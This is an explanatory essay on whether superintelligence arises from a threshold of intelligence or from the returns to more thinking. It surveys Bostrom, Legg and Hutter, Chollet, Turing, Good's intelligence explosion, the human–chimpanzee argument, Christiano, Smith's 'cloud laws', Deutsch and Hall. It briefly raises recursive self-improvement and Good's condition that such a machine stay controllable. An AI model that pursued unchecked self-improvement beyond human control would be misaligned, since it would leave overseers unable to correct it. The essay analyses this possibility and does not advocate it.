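# Does superintelligence depend on a threshold of intelligence or on the returns to more thinking?

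## What superintelligence, thresholds and diminishing returns mean

Superintelligence means a mind, in most discussions an AI system, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that would far outdo any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The usual definition today comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Most of the argument is about what such a mind could do in the world and how it would come about, which neither description specifies.

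Some people expect a threshold, a level of intelligence above which a new kind of ability or self-sustaining growth appears. Chalmers describes the best-known version in *The Singularity* (2010), in which machines smarter than people build still smarter machines, leading to an intelligence explosion. Thorstad, a critic of this view, lists Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among its defenders. Others accept that there is a threshold but believe humans crossed it long ago, so a machine could outpace us without thinking anything we could not understand. Thorstad and others expect diminishing returns, where each further unit of input adds less than the one before. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, this is because researchers have already made the easiest discoveries and any slow component can hold up the rest. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI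 company Anthropic, asks which other inputs set the limit once intelligence is very high, in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024).

### Faster, more numerous, or better

Speed superintelligence is one of three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes. It does what a human mind does, but much faster. His example, which *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes, is an emulation (a simulation of a whole human brain) running at ten thousand times the speed of the original. It could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, because four hours at that speed equal about four and a half years of human thinking. The rest of the world would not speed up, so a teacup falling to the carpet would seem to the emulation to take hours.

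A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. Companies and academic fields are weak examples, and ten million copies of one good engineer dividing a design among themselves would be a strong one. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, whether or not it is faster. A chimpanzee would presumably not work out algebra even in a thousand years, and Bostrom relies on this kind of analogy with other animals to explain the idea.

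*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that the forms of superintelligence help by different amounts on different tasks. For example, one person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one person at normal speed. Quality has no obvious unit, unlike speed and numbers, and nobody knows what multiplying the quality of a mind by ten would mean. This is one reason the dispute over thresholds is mostly about quality.

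### Two definitions of intelligence

The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed a large collection of definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations and a reward in return, and its goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Its universal intelligence is

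Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which by construction never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The sum runs over every environment with a computable description of this kind. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, because it excels in a single environment of small weight. A crude program that merely keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher.

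According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the highest possible score on this scale belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised. No computer can calculate K exactly, so the formula works as a definition but not as a test for real systems. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to simplicity as a reason to give simple environments more weight.

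The AI researcher Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes a more basic complaint. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can bring a system to any level of skill at a task and still leave it helpless at a new one. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks they could not prepare for, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. He sees no reason to assume in advance that human efficiency is an upper bound, although he also holds that intelligence has an optimum.

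Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, a question that separates the two definitions. The adult achieves more goals in more places, while the child may learn faster. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) sides with learning, because people call a quick learner gifted, but not someone who knows many facts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns, however, that the abstract puzzles Chollet built to test his definition may end up measuring aptitude for that class of puzzle.

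A system that improves because its makers trained it on ten times more data has become more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition, but possibly not by Chollet's. However, if intelligence is defined as success at achieving goals, then "more intelligence achieves more" is true on average by definition, and the claim is informative only about a particular task.

### Three curves that the debate runs together

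The word "returns" can refer to any of three relations, and it helps to give them names.

The cost curve shows how much intelligence a given amount of resources produces. For example, a law firm that doubles the salary it offers will attract better applicants, but probably not ones who are twice as good.

The results curve plots achievements in the world against intelligence, and "returns to intelligence" properly means the steepness of that curve. A better mechanic finds the fault sooner, but if the spare part is a week away, the customer still waits a week for the car. The part is a complement, an input without which more intelligence adds little. Amodei's example of a limiting factor is an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots.

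The feedback curve describes how intelligence produces more intelligence. It works like a gifted teacher whose pupils become teachers themselves. If each generation is 10% better than the one that taught it, ability grows by a factor of about 2.6 over ten generations. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, ability levels off about 21% above where it began.

Intelligence could be expensive to build and still be powerful once built, because the cost curve and the results curve can have different shapes, and we can infer very little about one from the other. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, gives them opposite shapes in *Three Observations* (2025). He writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, but that the value of each equal step in intelligence rises faster than exponentially. He offers no measurement of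 that value and doesn't say in what unit he counts intelligence, so his statement is better read as a conviction than as a finding, though it is coherent. Suppose resources of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 produce intelligence of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If each point of intelligence multiplies value by ten, value also rises from 1 to 1,000, and the diminishing returns on the cost curve don't appear in the final result. If each point only doubles value, a thousandfold increase in resources produces an eightfold increase in value.

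The same goes for the feedback curve. A system could transform chemistry without being any better than its predecessor at designing AI systems. A system could also be superb at designing AI systems, but its successors' new drugs would still have to wait for clinical trials.

### Two meanings of "diminishing", and a step

Even on a single curve, "diminishing returns" covers two different situations. The table follows two smooth curves and one step through the same inputs.

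| Input x | log10(x) | x/(1+x) | Step at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.990 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.999 | 1 |

Both smooth curves show diminishing returns. On the logarithm, the first gain of 1 takes 9 extra units of input and the third takes 900. An input of a million gives only 6, but with enough input the curve reaches any number. The curve x/(1+x) never reaches 1, and beyond an input of 1,000 the total remaining gain is less than 0.001. So a sceptic who shows that returns diminish has not yet shown that they run out, and an enthusiast who points to the logarithm has to explain where the next tenfold increase in input will come from.

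The step curve represents a sharp threshold, with no output below an input of 50 and full output above it. Real thresholds can be more gradual, and they can arise from curves that contain no jump. Suppose x/(1+x) is the chance of getting one step of a job right, and the job needs 100 correct steps in a row, with each error independent of the others. The chance of finishing is then below one in ten thousand at an input of 10, about 37% at 100 and about 90% at 1,000. The returns to more input seem to have nearly run out if we score single steps, but the same system seems to gain a new ability if we score finished jobs.

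### Ceilings and headroom

A ceiling is the best performance on a task that any mind could reach with the information available. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom because humans can already play it perfectly, so a superintelligence could only draw against a careful human.

There is no headroom with a fair coin either, but here it is because the information that would help is missing. Legg and Hutter illustrate their framework with a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses, before they settle, whether there will be zero, one or two heads. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other outcomes a quarter of the time. The best strategy is to always guess one head, which earns 50 cents a round on average, and more thinking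 can't improve on it.

If the coins are instead biased so that each lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds and exactly one head in only 18%. A player who keeps count and switches from guessing one head to guessing two wins more than four times as often as one who does not. Intelligence therefore helps here, up to a new ceiling of 81%. The ceiling also depends on the information available. A camera that measured the coins' spin in the air might raise it considerably for the same player.

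A ceiling is a limit on expected performance, so a less intelligent player can sometimes do better by luck. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger gives the player $10 each time they say "yes", but shoots them if they say "yes" in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern might say "no" in that round and live. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, given what the player could know.

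### If intelligence is not one quantity

Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that intelligence is a quantity a mind can have more or less of, as the discussion so far has assumed. They too define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments, but they find no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight those goals and environments. A system may score 3.56 on one model of intelligence and quite differently on another that is equally plausible. On their view, a graph of exponentially growing intelligence therefore lacks a proper vertical axis. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and below human level at others, with errors that few people would make.

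Legg and Hutter's formula fixes the weights mathematically, but only once a reference computer is chosen, because the length of the shortest program depends on which computer runs it. Legg and Hutter note that changing computers adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable machine. But each extra bit halves a weight, so twenty bits change it by a factor of about a million. Chollet rejects a single absolute scale and measures intelligence only relative to a chosen range of tasks, in practice the human one.

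Much of the debate survives the objection. Bostrom's definition compares minds domain by domain, and a system that beats the best humans in every domain beats them however the domains are weighted. Weights matter only when the system is better in some domains and worse in others, which is the case Chilson and Schwitzgebel think is most likely. The curves also still make sense if they plot things we can count, with compute (the amount of calculation spent on training or running a system), hours of thought or number of copies on one axis and results on a named task on the other. The answer to whether returns diminish may then differ between chess and drug design. The feedback curve needs only a measure of skill at AI research, not of intelligence in general. The objection does rule out claims like "a mind twice as intelligent would achieve twice as much", because the same facts would show rising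 or diminishing returns on a different but equally reasonable scale.

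## The case that greater intelligence brings new kinds of ability

The idea that minds have thresholds dates from the first years of computing, when Turing (1950), the British mathematician who helped found computer science, compared minds to piles of uranium. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a pile above a critical size the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds resemble the small pile, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. In a smaller number of people, one idea may lead to others until they form a whole theory. He called these minds supercritical, judged animal minds to be well below the critical point, and asked whether anyone could build a machine above it.

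In Turing's comparison, if each idea leads on average to k more and k is below 1, a single idea leads to 1/(1−k) ideas in all, counting itself. That is 10 ideas when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Raising k by 0.09 therefore multiplies the output of a mind at 0.9 by ten, but takes a mind at 0.1 only from 1.1 ideas to 1.2. At k = 1 the total no longer has a limit. Turing had no evidence that minds work like this, and he described the passage as "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than as a convincing argument.

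In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013), a theorist of AI risk, describes the first nuclear pile that people made critical, in Chicago in 1942. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that it would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. His team drew out a control rod in steps, and the neutron level rose and settled each time until a final pull of twelve inches, after which it kept climbing. The neutron multiplication factor, k, was then 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew so slowly only because a few of the neutrons arrive with a delay. With the same k among the immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he intends no argument by analogy, but the example shows that a process can be past its threshold and still be slow.

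In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that there is a critical level of complexity for machines that build other machines. Below that level, an automaton can only build simpler ones, as a machine tool makes parts less complicated than itself. Above it, an automaton can build its equal or something more complex, as living things have produced more elaborate descendants over time, and the process can become explosive. A builder can do this if it follows any description it receives and also copies the description into its offspring. A change in the description then passes to all later generations, and some changes add abilities.

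According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, von Neumann wanted to find the least complexity that evolution by natural selection requires. He thought self-copying alone was trivial, because crystals copy themselves without growing more complex. He guessed that the minimum would be millions of simple parts, and he admitted that nobody knew how to measure complexity. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later claimed to prove that such a threshold exists, though only within one formal model.

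In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966, sometimes dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design its own successors. The threshold is the point at which it takes over this work, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good predicted that one would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

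Good's first step, that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, follows almost directly from his definition of such a machine. An intelligence explosion requires a further premise, because each machine might improve on the last by less and less. Chalmers calls this premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent machines. Yudkowsky thinks Good set the starting point much higher than necessary, because a machine could begin improving itself long before it surpassed every human at every intellectual task.

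These thresholds are far apart. A bacterium is above von Neumann's, because it reproduces and its descendants can evolve into something more complex. According to Turing, a minority of living people are above his. Nobody is above Good's, which he argued for from a definition rather than from observations of minds. Later writers looked for evidence in the difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees, the largest that can be observed between close relatives.

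### The argument from chimpanzees

Both Yudkowsky and Bostrom rely on this comparison. Written out as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains.
2. Humans can do things, such as algebra and spaceflight, that chimpanzees cannot do at all.
3. The difference in brains is the main cause of the difference in what the two species can do.
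4. Human brains are probably not close to the best that a mind can be.
5. So another modest improvement in minds could bring another change as large as the last.

Yudkowsky says the human brain is around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues, who count neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei, reported in 2009 that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion of these are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer on which language and reasoning depend most. She estimates that the chimpanzee cortex has around 6 billion, so by this count humans have between two and three times as many cortical neurons.

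It is less clear whether that makes the whole difference modest. Yudkowsky thinks most of it lies in the brain's algorithms, meaning the way neurons process information. He argues that if enlarging an early hominid's brain had been enough to make a human, evolution would have got there much sooner, because selection can easily change the size of an organ. But nobody has a measure of how far the algorithms changed. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions that humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their genetic material. That doesn't settle how far the algorithms changed, because a few changes in the right genes can reorganise a great deal.

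In support of the fourth premise, Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that humans are probably closer to the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation than to the smartest possible one. We started ours as soon as we were able to, and evolution has had little time to improve us since. Yudkowsky adds that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, which he takes as a sign that our brains are badly suited to much of what we now use them for.

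Yudkowsky also cites the fossil record against the idea that returns had already begun to diminish. If a room is already as bright as its owner wants, a more efficient light bulb lets the owner spend less on electricity for the same brightness. Similarly, if thinking harder had brought our ancestors little benefit, better neural algorithms would have allowed their brains to shrink. Instead their brains grew, and the human brain now uses about 20% of the body's energy. Yudkowsky infers that extra thinking was still worth the energy it used over most of that history. He concedes that this gives no figure for the returns, and that the growth may have stopped, since Neanderthals possibly had larger brains than we do. The evidence also reflects only what helped our ancestors leave surviving offspring. A larger brain may have helped by letting them outwit rivals in the same band, which is a very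 different ability from inventing things.

The comparison can also be used to check general arguments that superhuman intelligence is impossible or useless. Chollet argued in 2017 that if brains decided success, the cleverest people would have proportionally exceptional power over their circumstances, and they do not. MIRI replies that the smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets either, but it would be wrong to infer that no human can walk on the Moon. Differences within a species need not reveal what a different design can do. Chollet also suggested that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them, and MIRI asks why the same trouble did not stop humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. This use of the comparison is sound, and it needs much weaker premises than the prediction of another leap. A sceptic has to identify an obstacle to exceeding human intelligence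 that was absent between chimpanzees and humans.

### Evolution's target and the role of culture

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that the comparison between chimpanzees and humans is weak evidence about how abruptly AI will improve. Evolution selected chimpanzees for living as chimpanzees, not for making technology or doing science. A slightly greater talent for engineering would have done little for an animal with no tools to improve and nobody to teach, so chimpanzees may be much worse at technology than a brain of their size could be. Once technology and teaching began to matter for our ancestors' survival, evolution selected for them and the ability rose quickly. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expects AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly.

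If he is right, the leap was sudden partly because the target changed, and people who expect an equally sudden leap in AI have much less evidence for it. His argument matters less for how high ability can go, since a gradual climb can still reach a level from which the starting point looks as limited as a chimpanzee looks to us. Developers may also neglect some abilities for years because their customers do not ask for them, and AI could then catch up in the same way.

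Other critics dispute the third premise. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that our species owes its power to knowledge that accumulates over generations and no individual could work out alone. European explorers repeatedly starved in places where local people lived well, because they lacked the local techniques for finding and preparing food. Henrich also cites tests in which two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better on learning from others. The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues similarly in *Reflections on Intelligence* that human abilities depend on a whole civilisation's tools and institutions, so it is a mistake to credit those abilities to the individual brain and then imagine one superior brain acquiring similar powers by itself.

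MIRI's own illustration partly supports these critics. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, since nobody then knew how pressure affects temperature. MIRI offers this as a small version of the gap between chimpanzees and humans. But people in 1517 had the same kind of brain as people today, so a large gap in ability arose without any improvement in the brain.

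Yudkowsky describes a difficulty in attributing human success to better brains. The more of that success we attribute to large populations and writing, the less we can attribute to brains, just as the more of a portfolio's 20% return came from shares, the less came from bonds. His imagined opponent answers that the causes depend on one another. Even with a brain implant that passed skills directly between them, chimpanzees would presumably not develop linear algebra in a million years. On this view, the capacity for culture is itself the threshold, and our ancestors crossed it because their individual brains changed.

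A simple model shows how a small difference between individuals could have such a large effect. Suppose each generation invents 10 new techniques and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If it passes on half, the group's stock settles at 20 techniques. At 90% it settles at 100, and at 99% at 1,000. This is the same sum as for Turing's ideas, with generations in place of replies. Animals that learn from their elders about twice as reliably, keeping 99% instead of 50%, can therefore end up with fifty times as many techniques to learn. If old techniques also help people find new ones, the stock can keep growing. Suppose people forget 5% of what they know each generation but invent new techniques equal to 10% of it. The stock then grows by about 5% a generation. Henrich's claim that culture produced most of human ability is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that a change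 in brains made the culture possible.

The model gives less support to the idea that the leap will repeat. If the same people stopped forgetting altogether, their stock of knowledge would grow by 10% a generation instead of 5%. That would make an enormous difference over centuries, but it would be the same kind of growth, only faster. A second threshold would require some other process that is still below its critical point today.

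The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a fairly small change in brains can, in the right conditions, lead to abilities that the earlier species lacked entirely. It doesn't show whether another such change is possible, because it is only one case, and we would not be here to discuss it if our ancestors had not gained those abilities. The physicist David Deutsch holds that people can already understand anything that anyone can explain. If he is right, no further leap of this kind is possible. Yudkowsky accepts that humans crossed thresholds but doubts that such a young species is 99% of the way over them, and he doubts even more that we have already passed all the big ones. That is a reasonable guess given how recently our species appeared, but the fossil record cannot confirm it.

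### Where a threshold above humans might lie

One candidate is the ability to hold a whole field in working memory. A researcher knows a small part of one subject, and that part shrinks as the subject grows. Human brains cannot expand to hold it all, as MIRI points out, and every newborn has to start from nothing. A mind that had all of medicine in view could notice that a side effect reported in one group of papers would treat a condition studied in another. People already make such connections when the right two specialists happen to meet, so for many discoveries the advantage would be speed. Holding a whole field in mind would be a new kind of ability if some ideas depend on so many facts at once that people could not assemble them through any series of conversations.

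Minds that could directly share what they learn would overcome another human limitation. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a single game against thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, guided by four chess masters. MIRI concludes that human brains combine poorly, probably because speech carries so little information between them. AI systems, by contrast, can exactly copy a skill that one of them has learned. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of telepathic Einsteins and suggests that humans might be only 1% of the way over the threshold of communication.

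He also gives the best objection, which is that most of the benefit may have come from going from sharing none of what people learn to sharing 1% of it. In that case, a thousand people who share 1% of their learning could outdo a hundred million who share none, but a thousand who share everything would still do worse than a hundred million who share 1%. He answers that printing came long after speech and writing, yet seems to have brought larger gains than either. It is hard to draw that conclusion from the history, though, because printing reached a larger population that already had much more to write down.

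The proposed new ability closest to Good's idea is that of a mind to edit its own design. People have invented farming, science and computers, but they have never been able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite how they think. Yudkowsky expects that a mind with access to its own source code could build new ways of representing each kind of problem, as well as run faster. It would be as if a person who struggled with geometry could install a better sense of space. This is the strongest candidate for a difference in kind, because no amount of teaching or teamwork gives people anything like it. But self-editing is useful only if the mind knows which changes would help, just as a surgeon with perfect instruments could not make a patient cleverer without a theory of how the brain produces thought.

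### Cloud laws

In a 2026 essay on his blog, Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith looks for an advantage that does not depend on being cleverer than a person, because he thinks individual human reasoning may already be close to its limit. He suggests that the world may contain "cloud laws", causal regularities that technology can exploit but that are too diffuse and complex for an individual to intuit or communicate. They would lie between the simple laws in a physics textbook and unpredictability.

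Smith's main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for the principles behind human communication and made little progress. Large language models, which are AI systems that learn from enormous quantities of text, then began to write like people, although nobody can say exactly how they do it. Smith wonders whether similar regularities exist in economics, sociology and political science, or in plasmas, turbulent air and exotic materials. If so, AI could make progress in fields where even large groups of very intelligent people have been unable to. He presents this as a disagreement with Chollet, who expects people with good external tools to nearly match machines. Smith replies that a group of people can only use patterns that some member can grasp and explain to the others, while a computer can work with the whole pattern at once.

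Language is an awkward example, however, because people already have the skill. Nearly every child learns to speak, so people can intuit the regularities of language even though they cannot write them down. The success of language models shows that a machine can also learn a skill that nobody can state as rules, which is an important discovery. But the models learned from a vast written record produced by people who had already mastered language, and no such record exists for plasmas.

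Protein folding fits Smith's definition better. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and in 2020 the AI company DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted many of those shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments determine them. No biologist can predict the shape by looking at the sequence of molecules, and no short formula predicts it. In 2013 Yudkowsky had named protein structure prediction as something a self-improving AI might achieve on its way to superintelligence. A specialised program did it without general intelligence or the ability to improve itself, which supports Smith's claim that such discoveries do not require a mind much smarter than ours. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and the regularity was of little use until those data had been collected.

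One of Smith's own examples weakens his contrast between people and machines. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking equipment that are so smooth that if one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss knows how the company does it. The knowledge consists of countless small techniques that different employees use, often without noticing. So an organisation can exploit a regularity that no member could hold in mind or explain, if it has decades for trial and error. In a case like this, AI would mainly add speed.

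Whether cloud laws would create a threshold depends on how their parts combine. Suppose an outcome is the sum of a thousand small, independent influences of equal size. A person who can follow ten of them explains 1% of the variation, a machine that follows five hundred explains half, and no new ability appears at any point in between. Now suppose a lamp is lit whenever an odd number of thirty switches are on, and each switch is on or off at random. Someone who sees twenty-nine switches can predict the lamp no better than a coin toss, while someone who sees all thirty is always right. This kind of rule produces a sharp threshold in how much a mind must hold at once. It is also very hard for both machines and people to find from examples, because a nearly correct guess at the rule predicts the lamp no better than a completely wrong one. The patterns that large models find most easily are probably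 closer to the first kind, where more capacity brings steady gains.

In social science, a regularity in people's behaviour may also disappear once someone uses it, as when shoppers learn to expect a sale and stop buying in the weeks before. Predicting past data well is therefore not enough to show that a cloud law exists. A convincing test would compare a large model with a short formula and a team of experts on new cases, including some where somebody had acted on the predictions. Smith reports no such comparison for the fields on his list, and he presents the idea as a possibility.

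## The case that humans have already crossed the only threshold

David Deutsch accepts that a threshold separates people from apes but thinks it was the last one. Machines may come to think faster and remember more than we do, but on his view they will never have a thought that a person could not follow. His argument rests partly on a result about computers that is much better established than the conclusion he draws from it.

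### Universality in computers

Early calculating machines each did one job, but in 1936 Turing showed on paper that a single machine could do all their jobs. His imaginary machine has a paper tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed list of rules. A typical rule is "in state 3, if the square contains a 1, write a 0, move left and go to state 5". One list of rules makes a machine that adds, and another makes a machine that sorts names.

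A list of rules is a string of symbols, so it can go on a tape. Turing designed a machine that reads another machine's list from its tape and applies it to data stored elsewhere on the tape. It looks up the rule that fits, makes the change, notes the new state and repeats. It needs no new rules of its own, however complicated the machine it imitates. This ability is called universality, and it is why a phone can run apps invented after it was made. In 1996 the mathematician Yurii Rogozhin described a universal machine with only 22 rules. Extra parts make such a machine faster but don't add to what it can compute, as long as it has enough time and memory.

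Turing proved this for machines of his own kind. Deutsch's essay "Creative Blocks", published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School (2012), makes the broader claim that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory could imitate the behavior of any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as anyone likes. He told the investor Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files II*, that aliens might have computers with more speed or memory than ours, but none that could compute something ours cannot, unless quantum theory is wrong. *Why no AGI?* (2015), on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, questions whether Deutsch's proof from the 1980s established this, since it concerned quantum computers and a broader idea of computation than Turing's. The doubt makes little difference, because an ordinary computer can calculate whatever a quantum computer can, though sometimes enormously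 more slowly.

### People as universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that anyone who can create explanations at all can, in principle, understand every explanation. He expects the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that thinks as people do, by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses.

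He compares this to other inventions that suddenly became universal, such as numerals. Standard Roman numerals have no symbol above M, so writing ever larger numbers takes ever longer rows of Ms, or new symbols. With ten digits whose value depends on their position, we can write any whole number. With a hundred digits, we could write the same numbers in half the space, but no new ones. If explaining is like this, a machine could explain things more efficiently than we can, but it could not explain anything we couldn't.

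The universality of computers does not prove that people are universal explainers. A laptop is a universal computer, yet Deutsch wrote in 2012 that nobody had any idea how to program one to create explanations. The ability must therefore come from the program that our brains run, and nobody has shown that this program is universal. Deutsch nevertheless argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that human brains can think anything an AGI can, because thinking is computation and a universal computer can emulate any other. That shows only that a person could carry out each step of the AGI's calculation, not that the person would understand it. The philosopher John Searle illustrated the difference in 1980 by imagining a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook and understands none of them.

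Deutsch also argues against the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we lack something that no tool can supply, then part of the world is inexplicable. He considers that view no better than believing in the supernatural, because anyone could defend a myth by saying that only higher beings understand how it works.

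This is good advice for scientists, because "our brains cannot grasp it" explains nothing and discourages people from looking further, but it is less convincing as a proof. Something that only cleverer minds can explain still has an explanation, even if we can't use it. Deutsch rules this out because he believes there is only one kind of explainer, which is the point in dispute.

He also has to explain why people could think for hundreds of thousands of years but hardly improved their tools. In the 2019 essay, he argues that evolution favoured thinking because it let people copy complicated skills such as making fire, which requires guessing what each step is for. He says societies then preserved those skills by brutally suppressing new ideas. There is little direct evidence of this, and the archaeological record would look the same if small groups had forgotten techniques as fast as they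 invented them. On either account, a mind can be past the threshold for a very long time before it makes much progress.

### Hall's arguments for and against

In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall uses "universality" in a slightly different sense, to mean a level of learning ability above which a mind can keep improving itself without limit. He asks whether such a level exists and whether humans have reached it.

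He argues against it by pointing out that chimpanzees will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, however long they work on it. Every animal can learn only certain kinds of things, and the same may be true of people, since we learn a great deal in childhood and then largely settle into a fixed understanding of the world. Attempts to build self-improving programs had also failed for fifty years. The most promising, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, made discoveries for a while and then stalled. Finally, a learner cannot generalise unless it favours some guesses over others before seeing the data. Stronger preferences make it learn faster but suit it to fewer subjects, so a learner that is both fast and fully general may be impossible.

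The argument from failed programs has become much weaker. Hall called automatic programming one of the most poorly developed parts of AI, but language models now write many working programs.

On the other side, Hall cites Ray Solomonoff's mathematical method of prediction, which would eventually find any regularity in any data. No computer can run it exactly, but programs can approximate it more and more closely, and there is no known level at which they must stop improving. Evolution also suggests that searching for improvements doesn't always get harder as structures grow, since life should otherwise have stalled at single cells. Hall also points to the Neanderthals, who kept nearly the same technology for 100,000 years despite their large brains. He thinks only a difference in kind, such as general learning ability, could explain why modern humans achieved so much more.

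Hall finds the scientific community the most compelling example of universality. Individual scientists forget things, get set in their ways and die, but the community replaces them. Sometimes a maverick such as Alfred Wegener, who proposed that continents drift, is right when nearly everyone else is wrong. Science has no obvious upper limit, and if engineers can build one human-level machine, they can build a community of them. Hall concludes that universality is possible and that we have at least one example of it.

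He is less sure about individuals. He suggests that the average person may fall just short of the threshold, because research seems to require an IQ of about 140 and only about 1% of people become scientists or engineers. The 1% figure is weak evidence, since the number of scientists also depends on how many jobs there are for them, and it grew greatly in the twentieth century without any change in our brains. Deutsch would reject the suggestion, because he thinks every person has universality. Four centuries of scientific success give both of them some support, but don't prove that we will never meet a scientific problem too hard for us.

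### Superintelligence as better equipment

A recent version of the view holds that "superintelligence" is a misleading name for ordinary intelligence with better equipment. AI researchers explain why machines will surpass us by pointing to circuits that switch far faster than neurons, larger memories, and copies that share what they learn. On this view, these are all larger amounts of something people already have.

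Defenders of this view add that there are only a few basic ways to solve a problem and that people already use them all, so a more powerful mind could only use them better. This would limit the kind of intelligence a mind can have, but not its speed or scale. The argument depends on the list of methods being complete, and the main reason to think it is complete is that nobody has been able to imagine another. Even if the argument is right, greater speed or scale could let a mind do things people can't, just as building a skyscraper takes a crane even though people can lift things themselves.

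### The cost of universality

Universality guarantees that a calculation is possible, but puts no limit on how long it takes. A person can in principle do everything a language model does, but too slowly for it to make a practical difference. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) performs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each short word it writes. Someone who did one of these every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need more than 60,000 years to write the first word.

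In December 2025, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said that humans are highly specialised and only seem general. He said we are bad at chess, for example, because we cannot remember enough branches of the game. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that brains are approximately Turing machines and could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. According to Webull, LeCun then conceded the theoretical point, but said that the brain is extremely inefficient at most computations and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

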